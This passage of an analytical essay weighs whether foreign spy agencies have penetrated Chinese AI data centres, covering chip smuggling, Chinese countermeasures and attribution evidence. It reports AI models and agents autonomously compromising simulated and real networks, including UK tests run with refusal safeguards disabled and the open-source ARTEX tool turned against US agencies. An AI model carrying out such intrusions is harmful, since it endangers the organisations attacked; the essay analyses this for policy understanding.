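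If those allegations are true, people outside the manufacturer's control unpacked, moved and repacked the machines. The final buyer would find it hard to tell whether an intelligence service, as well as the smugglers, had opened a box.

Altering the AI chips would be difficult because they are meant to accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. One easier target is the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. An implant there would survive even if the buyer wiped the disks and reinstalled everything.

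The intermediaries are also easier to reach than a laboratory in China, because many of them work in countries where American investigators and spies can operate. The office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a Rounds bill, passed by the Senate in May 2026, that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. These informants would be sources for law enforcement, but their information could also help the NSA.

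Bloomberg recently found hardware from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell generation, which the US doesn't allow to be sold to China, at a data centre in Shanghai. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

### What officials allege about the MSS and chips

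The MSS may itself be helping to bring such chips into China. In November 2026 Buckley and Barnes reported in the *New York Times* that the ministry had made obtaining advanced chips a priority, citing anonymous current and former security officials from the United States, Europe and other Asian countries. The officials said that MSS head Chen Yixin had set up a team that reported directly to him, helped Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips, and gathered intelligence on the chip industry. They said the campaign had been under way for at least two years.

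Chen's writing supports part of this. In a Communist Party journal in April 2026, he called for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and for work on technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading". This shows that the MSS considers chips part of its mission, but it doesn't show that the MSS smuggles them. The officials came from several countries, but they may have relied on shared intelligence.

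The campaign has attracted attention because Megaspeed's former director, Alice Huang, has been accused of spying, an allegation China denies. Buckley and Barnes say her precise role in the chip effort remains unclear. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence on whether she was an agent.

If the allegations are true, the MSS warned sensitive organisations about foreign chips while helping Chinese companies get them. The two policies are compatible, because a company that trains commercial models may reasonably accept a risk that a weapons laboratory should not. An MSS team that chose the suppliers could also check the machines on arrival, which a private buyer might not know how to do. But a foreign service that recruited one of those suppliers could get tampered servers delivered to the companies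 the MSS was helping.

### China's countermeasures

China began restricting foreign chips before the H20 dispute. In May 2023, the American memory chip maker Micron failed a security review by China's internet regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from the company. Geopolitechs reports that some operators also removed Micron's products from their supply chains.

Restrictions on AI chips came later. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Existing centres and purely private ones could apparently keep their foreign chips.

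Nvidia is still in the Chinese market. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. It has stopped selling the H200, the best chip the US government allows it to sell there, and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Chips already installed in China may run for years.

China is replacing foreign software too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that a secret 2022 government directive, known as Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Its unnamed sources said officials feared the software could collect confidential information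 and send it abroad.

The fear that foreign security software could be used for spying is reasonable, because such software can read almost every file on a computer, and many products send suspicious files to their maker for analysis. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 because of similar fears about Russia. But a company that switches to worse security software may become easier to hack, and the switch itself creates risks while staff learn the new system.

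Chinese officials have also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025. Those who went had to report their plans in advance and describe their meetings when they returned. Officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them to use in negotiations. In March 2025 the American technology publication *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

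These travel restrictions make it harder for a foreign service to approach researchers, copy their laptops or hack their phones while they are abroad. They don't prevent recruitment inside China, and a researcher who resents losing a passport may be easier to recruit. Officials gave most of the travel and software orders privately, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials still enforce them.

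### Whether Chinese hardware is safer

Chinese chips remove Washington's leverage as a supplier. The US government can't order Huawei to add a location check, withhold updates or hand over customers' records. This may be reason enough to accept slower chips in a military data centre that must keep working in a war.

The advantage is smaller against espionage. Researchers around the world have looked for flaws in Nvidia's products for years, and the company publishes fixes for those it confirms. Fewer outsiders can buy Huawei's AI chips and test them. A 2021 Chinese rule further discourages outside scrutiny by forbidding people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Some flaws in Chinese chips may therefore go unfixed for longer, and an intelligence service that found one would have no reason to report it.

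Relying on one supplier could also be a problem. If 100 state-funded data centres all ran the same Huawei chips and software, an intelligence service that knew of one exploitable flaw might be able to use it at all of them, compared with only 25 if the centres were divided equally among four suppliers. But China's data centres weren't very varied when most of them bought from Nvidia, so a mixture of chips from Huawei and smaller Chinese companies such as Cambricon could be an improvement.

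Chinese hardware makers are also intelligence targets. The NSA took source code from Huawei more than a decade ago, and a service that obtained the company's current code could search it for flaws without access to a data centre. In 2025 the Canadian research firm TechInsights found that Huawei's leading AI chips still contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Even if they succeed, foreign suppliers could still provide up to 30% of China's semiconductors.

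Many of the methods an intruder is most likely to use also work equally well whether the chips are Chinese or foreign. For example, an intruder can use a stolen administrator's password to get into a cluster of Huawei chips just as easily.

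## What AI tools for finding software flaws have changed

Someone still has to steal that password, move through the network and keep the access from being noticed. Until recently, skilled people had to do all of this, but AI models can now do part of it. This matters most for the claim that foreign services are inside some Chinese computing centres, because when each intrusion takes less of skilled people's time, a service can attack provincial sites it would once have ignored.

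### Why a service could hold only so many targets

Zero-days were scarce because experts needed a long time to find a flaw in well-tested software and write a working exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Each use risked exposing the flaw, so an intelligence agency would rarely have used one on an ordinary data centre in Guizhou.

Skilled operators were scarce too. Suppose an agency has ten operators for Chinese computing centres, each working 1,600 hours a year, and that breaking into a centre takes 200 hours and maintaining access takes another 200 hours a year. The ten could break into 80 centres in their first year, but maintaining access to those centres would then take all their time. If an AI tool did three-quarters of the work, they could maintain access to 320 centres, more than the number of Chinese-owned AI data centres that Strider and SCSP identified.

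If flaws were easier to find, an intelligence service would also be less likely to lose the access it has. A service with many exploits can use different ones at different sites, so a defender who discovers one intrusion learns less about the others.

The service also has to make sense of what it collects, and the NSA complained of having too much data from Huawei alone. Models that translate and summarise documents probably help with this too, though a summary is only useful if an analyst knows what to ask for.

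### The first simulated attacks

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In short exercises that each tested a particular skill, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

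The other test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network. It had 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and covered about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. Results on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control physical equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of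 10 attempts.

These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. The model also started with access to the network. Its mistakes had no consequences, whereas on a live network a failed attempt might set off an alarm and end the operation. The tests did not measure whether the model could stay unnoticed for years, which is usually what an intelligence service wants. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

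### A harder test in December 2026

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run. The models started without login credentials and had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give them control of those systems. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI laboratory's office network more closely than the earlier simulations did.

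| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
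| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for the two models and reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Even twelve successes in twelve runs would not show that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in twenty.

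The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, the computing for one run against each of the 106 operating AI data centres that Strider and SCSP counted would cost about $18,000, which would hardly limit the NSA. A real operation would cost much more, because the agency would first have to get into each network and would want people to supervise.

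Zero Energy had automated security software but no staff watching for intruders. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, although an agency with special access might get a version without them anyway. AISI still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

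Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

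If he is right about British networks, the same is probably true of Chinese ones, given what Dakota Cary says about Chinese security. The result applies less directly to the machines that train AI models. The attackers in Zero Energy aimed to control Windows systems, which are common in offices, while training clusters generally run Linux. An intruder who took over a laboratory's office computers would still need a way into the cluster, although an administrator's computer might provide one.

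### AI-assisted intrusions on real networks

Attackers have already used AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, against governments. In early July 2026, up to eight agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts findings by the Israeli security company Dream that the agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but did not say who was responsible.

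A Chinese engineer released ARTEX, a more widely used tool, in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes an FBI alert of 13 November, which warned that intruders using ARTEX had sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. The *New York Times* later reported, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The CIA system was unclassified. The FBI alert did not connect ARTEX to those breaches, and China denies responsibility.

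ARTEX mostly tries known flaws that the target hasn't fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. So an attacker can benefit from AI without a model that can discover zero-days. A data centre in China that is slow to patch is exposed to the same kind of attack. Because ARTEX is open-source, a Chinese investigator who found traces of it would learn little about who was responsible.

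The tool also tends to try one flaw after another, which makes it easier to detect. This approach suits a criminal who wants data quickly, but an intelligence service seeking lasting access would have to use the tool more selectively.

### Reports of American use

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the US defence department was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese critical infrastructure. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*, which relays the report, says the aim was to find weaknesses and build them into war plans. Its headline says development had begun, but its text describes only discussions, with no decision on which companies would take part or to what extent. The *Financial Times*'s anonymous sources predicted that the plan would greatly improve the military's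 ability to enter enemy systems in a conflict, though the tool may not have existed yet.

The reported targets included power facilities and sensitive networks, but not AI laboratories. Still, data centres need electricity, so knowing the power grid's weaknesses could help someone shut them down.

Reports about the NSA and Mythos began in April, when two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the agency was using the model but did not make clear what for. Other organisations with access were mainly searching their own systems for flaws. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA also started with its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's.

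In June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers worked on live operations or only on setting up and adapting the model.

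Outlets that repeated the story disagreed about whether the NSA was already using Mythos for offensive operations. TechRepublic wrote that the agency had "begun exploring" offensive use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* said the agency was already using Mythos this way, and its full headline added "against China and Iran". Its text says only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks there. The reports support the claim that the NSA has the model and is at least preparing to use it for hacking, but they don't name any Chinese network that the NSA has entered with it.

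The anonymous sources' motives are also unknown. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A story that the NSA valued Anthropic's model would have helped the company, but that doesn't make the story false or show that Anthropic was behind it.

Officials have been more open about their general aims. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA also has a leading role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models, which could serve defence as well as offence. The deputy director didn't say which companies take part.

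The NSA is also reorganising. Global Times' *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency plans five new organisations, including one for AI and one for China, and aims to have them fully working by mid-January 2027. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the United States was conducting a broader range of espionage against China, including against Chinese companies. Ellis's remark is a public statement of intent, but it doesn't mention AI tools or any particular victim.

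### China's response

On 2 March 2026, soon after the first *Financial Times* report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had raised "serious concerns" with the United States. MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that she also accused Washington of attacking and pre-positioning itself in China's key infrastructure even before AI was available. She treated the press report as credible but offered no separate evidence for it.

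MSS head Chen Yixin was more specific about the technology in his September article in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into attack routes and carry out complex hacking tasks. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

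Chen's restraint is weak evidence that the MSS had no such case, because the ministry has accused the NSA of other attacks in detail. But the MSS might not be able to tell which model an intruder had used, or might be keeping a discovery secret. He was also making a policy argument. He criticised foreign export controls and closed American models, and did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

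Shen Yi, a Chinese academic at Fudan University, told *Global Times* that the NSA's reorganisation suggested more spying on China but was not evidence that any specific attack had begun.

### What defenders gain

A defender can run the same kind of model on its own software and fix the flaws it finds. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026) reports that the NSA found multiple flaws in its own systems this way. If even the NSA had missed these flaws, less careful organisations have presumably missed many more.

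Some of these discoveries help China without any effort on its part. When Microsoft fixes a flaw that an American tester found with Mythos, its Chinese customers can install the fix too. Any agency that had been secretly using the flaw against a Chinese target can no longer do so once the target updates. According to Martin, reports of new flaws have reached record levels, so the NSA's older zero-days are probably expiring faster than they used to.

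Chinese software benefits less from this, because few of the organisations with early access to Mythos are likely to spend time fixing products that only Chinese organisations use. As China replaces foreign software, it therefore has to do more of the search for flaws itself.

Whether defenders can catch up also depends on how many flaws a product contains. In a hypothetical program with 10 exploitable flaws, the defender's model finds and fixes each with a probability of 80%, and the attacker's model finds each with a probability of 50%, independently. The attacker then has about a 65% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. If the defender's rate rises to 95%, the attacker's chance drops to 22%, but if the program has 100 flaws, it is 92% even at the defender's higher rate. In practice, both models would tend to find the same easy flaws, which helps the defender. Small, carefully written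 programs could become very hard to attack, while large, old ones might stay vulnerable for years.

A fix also has to be installed. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days, and to assume that any internet-facing system they can't patch or monitor may already be compromised. A data centre in the middle of a long training run would find it difficult to install fixes that quickly. Many Chinese state-owned enterprises would probably struggle too, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes their cybersecurity as notoriously poor.

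Fixing a flaw doesn't remove an implant, but it stops the intruder from using the same flaw to return if the implant fails or an administrator reinstalls the machine.

### How long an American advantage might last

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate was based on two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February on short exercises, but only one from November 2025 on simulated networks.

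Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so if the lag were the same for a model of its ability, a Chinese open-weight equivalent would have been due between early August and early November 2026. ChinaTalk reports that a co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June that China would have one before the end of the year. But AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

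How far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, trails the best models depends on the test. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, only about three months after the first model to do so. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK and US government testers, found it far behind at building exploits. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code. The best models ran code of their choice on the target for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. A Chinese defender using Kimi K3 might therefore find many weaknesses in its network and still underestimate how badly a better-equipped intruder could exploit them.

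The gap between intelligence services could be wider or narrower than the gap between released models. The NSA had Mythos while Anthropic was keeping it from the public, so it can start using a model before the release date from which AISI measures the gap. The MSS may also have access to unreleased Chinese models. Chinese hackers use American models too. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

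Chinese models do cost less. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a defender could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. More attempts don't help with a flaw that the model can't recognise, but the lower price would let a Chinese provincial government check many neglected systems for ordinary mistakes.

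The newest estimate of the lag is similar. In December Haigh cited AISI reporting that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months, and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. American companies will probably have better models by then, so the United States could keep a lead even though each advantage lasts only a few months. The lead would matter less if the best models began to run out of serious flaws to find, but the Zero Energy results show no sign of that yet.

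Beijing could shorten the gap by giving its own organisations early access to a strong Chinese model. ChinaTalk describes a staged release in which ministries and major state companies would search their own systems for flaws before the public could use the model. Three of its contributors rated this the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. In the same scenario, the MSS would look for flaws to exploit abroad before the public release.

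An intruder who got into a Chinese data centre in mid-2026 could still have access after China had caught up, provided the implant stayed hidden. Better Chinese models would also help find implants, by searching logs and software for traces that human investigators had missed. If the NSA has used its lead to break into many Chinese computing centres, the MSS might start finding the implants in 2027, though it would not necessarily disclose them.

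## How strong the case is that Chinese AI computing is already penetrated

Outsiders can't tell from public silence whether a Chinese laboratory never had an American implant, has one that is still hidden, or had one that the MSS found and kept secret. They have to rely on traces on hacked machines, leaked documents, official accusations, and inference from what an intelligence service wants and can do.

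### Traces on hacked machines

The closest thing to public forensic evidence about Chinese AI companies concerns NightEagle, the hacking group that *Global Times* called American in August 2026. The Chinese security company Qi'anxin had described the group a year earlier, at a conference in Malaysia and in a technical report. Cimpanu (2025), in *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT*, lists AI companies, chipmakers, quantum technology firms and defence companies among its targets. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that tries to stay in its victims' networks.)

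The group hid well by activating its server's address only while it was working. Its implant tried to contact the server every few hours, but 99% of the time the address didn't lead to a working server. The group also used different servers for each victim. It read email through what Qi'anxin believed was a zero-day in Microsoft Exchange, and it also targeted source code and backups. Backups may contain model weights, but Cimpanu doesn't mention any theft of weights or access to a training cluster.

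Qi'anxin placed the group in North America mainly because of its working hours, which The Hacker News (2025) gives as 9pm to 6am Beijing time. Cimpanu reports that the researchers thought this pointed to the West Coast, but in California those hours are 6am to 3pm in summer. They better fit the East Coast, where the NSA has its headquarters. The reported window matches the combined summer and winter hours of a nine-to-five team in Maryland, which would be active from 9pm to 5am Beijing time in summer and from 10pm to 6am in winter, because the United States changes its clocks and China doesn't.

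That may be a coincidence, and the hours are no harder to fake than those in the Northwestern Polytechnical University case. Dated logs would be much better evidence than the hours alone if they showed the group's working day moving by an hour on the dates when American clocks change.

Repetition can make such evidence look stronger than it is. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes NightEagle as a North American group with state backing or links. But the entry cites news coverage and a threat briefing from the days after Qi'anxin's announcement, so it is not a second investigation. Qi'anxin has not formally named a country. It also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a formidable new intruder.

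NightEagle is not the only group that has broken into AI companies. Qi'anxin has tracked another, UTG-Q-010, whose earlier victims were in gaming, AI and healthcare.

### Leaks and official statements

Leaked documents written by an intruder's own staff are more direct evidence of who was responsible than the hours the intruder worked. But the staff may have described plans as achievements, and outsiders see only what the leaker took and published. When someone posted data from the Chinese security company KnownSec in November 2025, few people downloaded it before it disappeared, so DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) is based on 65 document images, a small part of the leaked data.

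An official accusation may draw on informants and intercepted messages that no private company has. More careful accusations also indicate how sure the government is. American intelligence agencies follow a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Confidence is separate from probability, so an analyst might think something likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on a single source.

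In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American AI companies could find the queries in their own logs, but not what officials in Beijing knew, so that part of the accusation must come from intelligence or from general reasoning about how China works. Nothing Defense One quotes indicates which.

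The MSS does not use such a scale. The Record reported that the MSS claimed "ironclad evidence" for its accusation about the National Time Service Center, so outsiders can't tell which parts it was less sure of.

Governments also choose which cases to announce, and victims have their own reasons to mislead. A hacked company may say nothing, or it may blame a famous intelligence agency because that is less embarrassing than admitting that an amateur guessed a password.

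### When the accuser would accuse anyway

An accusation is strong evidence only if the accuser would be much less likely to make it if it were false. China has political reasons to accuse the NSA whether or not the accusation is true. TRT World's *Did the US hack China's aeronautics, space research university?* (2022) quotes Ben Read of the American security company Mandiant, who said Chinese state media's claims about US hacking mostly contained older information. Feng reports that in August 2026, when reporters asked a Foreign Ministry spokesman about Chinese hacking, he brought up the time centre again.

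The more often China makes false accusations, the weaker each accusation is as evidence of hacking. In a hypothetical case, the NSA has hacked 100 of 1,000 Chinese institutes. China discovers and announces 40 of those intrusions. By mistake or for political effect, it also accuses the NSA of hacking 180 of the 900 institutes that the agency never touched. Only 40 of the 220 accusations are true, so an accusation raises the chance that a particular institute was hacked from 10% to 18%. If China made 18 false accusations instead of 180, the chance would rise to 69%. If it accused the NSA equally often over hacked and unhacked institutes, the chance would stay at 10%.

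Nobody outside China knows what share of Chinese accusations are false, and the share probably varies with how detailed they are. Inventing a stolen password, an infected update server and the dates on which the intruder used them takes more effort than blaming the NSA for a burst of traffic from American addresses, and it gives critics more to check. Detailed accusations therefore deserve more weight than vague ones, but repeating an accusation adds no evidence for it.

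### Twenty sites and a shared supplier

Inference from capability and motive requires no evidence from the victim, so people can apply it to almost any site. It is much better at showing that some site has been hacked than at showing which one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 20 computing centres has an independent 10% chance of having been penetrated by a foreign service. There is then an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one has been penetrated, but only a 10% chance for any particular centre.

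Now suppose all 20 centres use the same maintenance contractor, an intruder can get in only through that contractor, and there is a 10% chance that an intruder has done so. Each centre's chance is still 10%, but either all of them have an intruder or none does. The chance that at least one centre has an intruder falls from 88% to 10%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle row below is based on an assumed 5% chance that an intruder has reached all 20 centres through the contractor and, if not, a 5.3% chance of a separate break-in at each one.

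| How intruders get in | Chance for a named centre | Chance that at least one of the 20 has an intruder | Chance for a second centre once investigators find an intruder in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately at each centre | 10% | 88% | 10% |
| Either way | 10% | 68% | 53% |
| Only through the shared contractor | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Shared suppliers make it less certain that at least one centre has an intruder, but they also mean that one confirmed intrusion makes others much more likely. If the expert quoted by *Global Times* is right that UTG-Q-020 reached large numbers of government computers through contractors, a Chinese office that shares a contractor with one of its victims has good reason to worry. The table holds each centre's chance of having an intruder at 10% to make the rows comparable. In practice, intruders would put more effort into a contractor with access to 20 centres,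 which would raise the figures.

The centres also share a potential intruder, the NSA. If it is worse at staying hidden in Chinese networks than outsiders assume, it is worse at all 20. Uncertainty about the NSA's skill should therefore lower confidence below 88%, even if the centres share no suppliers.

### The argument for penetration

The NSA has already got into Chinese targets that were probably harder to breach than a provincial data centre, including Huawei and a Chinese intelligence operation. AI is now among the subjects the US government most wants to understand, and there are far more potential targets than in 2013.

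Known weaknesses support the argument, though all of them are outside the training clusters. One is the database that DeepSeek left open. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* also cites the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, which reported weak encryption and possible database flaws in DeepSeek's platform. Dakota Cary told Yee that Chinese policymakers themselves would describe their country's cybersecurity as "still improving".

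TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that found serious security problems at American AI companies. If the MSS could get into American data centres, the NSA could probably get into Chinese ones. This argument concerns only what the NSA could do and is not evidence that it has tried.

Some remarks by American officials are more informative, because they suggest that the government knows things about Chinese laboratories that outside researchers don't. In April 2025 NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, could not confirm DeepSeek's claim that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were designed to comply with US export rules. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, the institute's paper, found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the rules, and warned that it was hard to work out a laboratory's hardware from its results.

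Two months later, a senior US official said that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to The Japan Times (2025). Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said that the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the United States expected the company to remove the technical signs of their use.

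Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building, so if the official was right, the information came from somewhere else. An implant in DeepSeek's network could have supplied it, but so could a smuggler turned informant, a supplier's records or an intercepted phone call. The remark about removing the signs is the strongest hint of inside access, because it concerns what the company planned to do. But an analyst could have guessed it, since CSIS had already pointed out that a laboratory using banned chips would have a reason to conceal them.

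The official declined to explain how the government knew, and the accusation also helped the case for enforcing export rules more strictly. The accusation is fairly good evidence that Washington has sources of some kind on DeepSeek, but weak evidence that one of them is an implant.

### The argument for doubt

Nobody has published forensic evidence of a foreign service in the training systems of a leading Chinese laboratory. How much this counts against the claim depends on how often such intrusions become public. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 imaginary institutes were hacked. If evidence had emerged for 5 of the 100, 95 of the remaining 995 would still be hacked, so the chance that any one of them was hacked would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. If evidence had emerged for 50, the chance would fall to 5.3%. Many of the experts who spoke to RAND thought that most top-level state attacks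 never become public, so the smaller reduction is probably more realistic.

China's counter-intelligence is a better reason to doubt that its AI computing is already penetrated. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that Beijing alone is thought to have more than a million surveillance cameras, many of them linked to facial recognition. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer, warned that stored data could expose a traitor days or months later. Cameras make it harder to recruit an employee who could supply a password or explain what a file means, though they don't stop a remote hacker.

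China also watches its networks. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) describes how Chinese intelligence got into a temporary CIA system for communicating with sources. According to former officials, Chinese intelligence could then reach the main system through a gap that may have been open for only a few months. Even in 2010, China's internet controls flagged unusual traffic, which is a danger to any implant that has to send files abroad. But if the Tianjin seller's account is true, the controls missed six months of very large transfers.

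American intelligence may not have recovered what it lost then. Political Wire's *American Spies Confront a New, Formidable China* (2023) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the CIA was still struggling to rebuild its human sources in China. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a former senior intelligence official told the *Journal*, "We have no real insight into leadership plans and intentions in China at all." The official was talking about Communist Party leaders, not company computers, but it would be odd for a country with excellent access to Chinese networks in general to know so little about those leaders.

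### Why American ignorance proves little

Sceptics can also point out that Chinese advances keep surprising Washington. Chip Usher of SCSP told The Cipher Brief that Chinese breakthroughs had shocked the national security community before, citing Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. That phone, released in 2023, contained a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many officials had thought possible under US export controls.

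Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called DeepSeek's success a "jarring moment" for the US government and her company (Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI had told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, so the estimate was right, but according to Mulligan, nobody had expected the first competitor to catch up to be Chinese.

Public knowledge of China's AI computing is still poor. ChinaTalk says that no one has high-confidence estimates of the country's AI compute, because satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains or how heavily it uses them. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) complains of an "analytical vacuum" in American policy and notes that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026.

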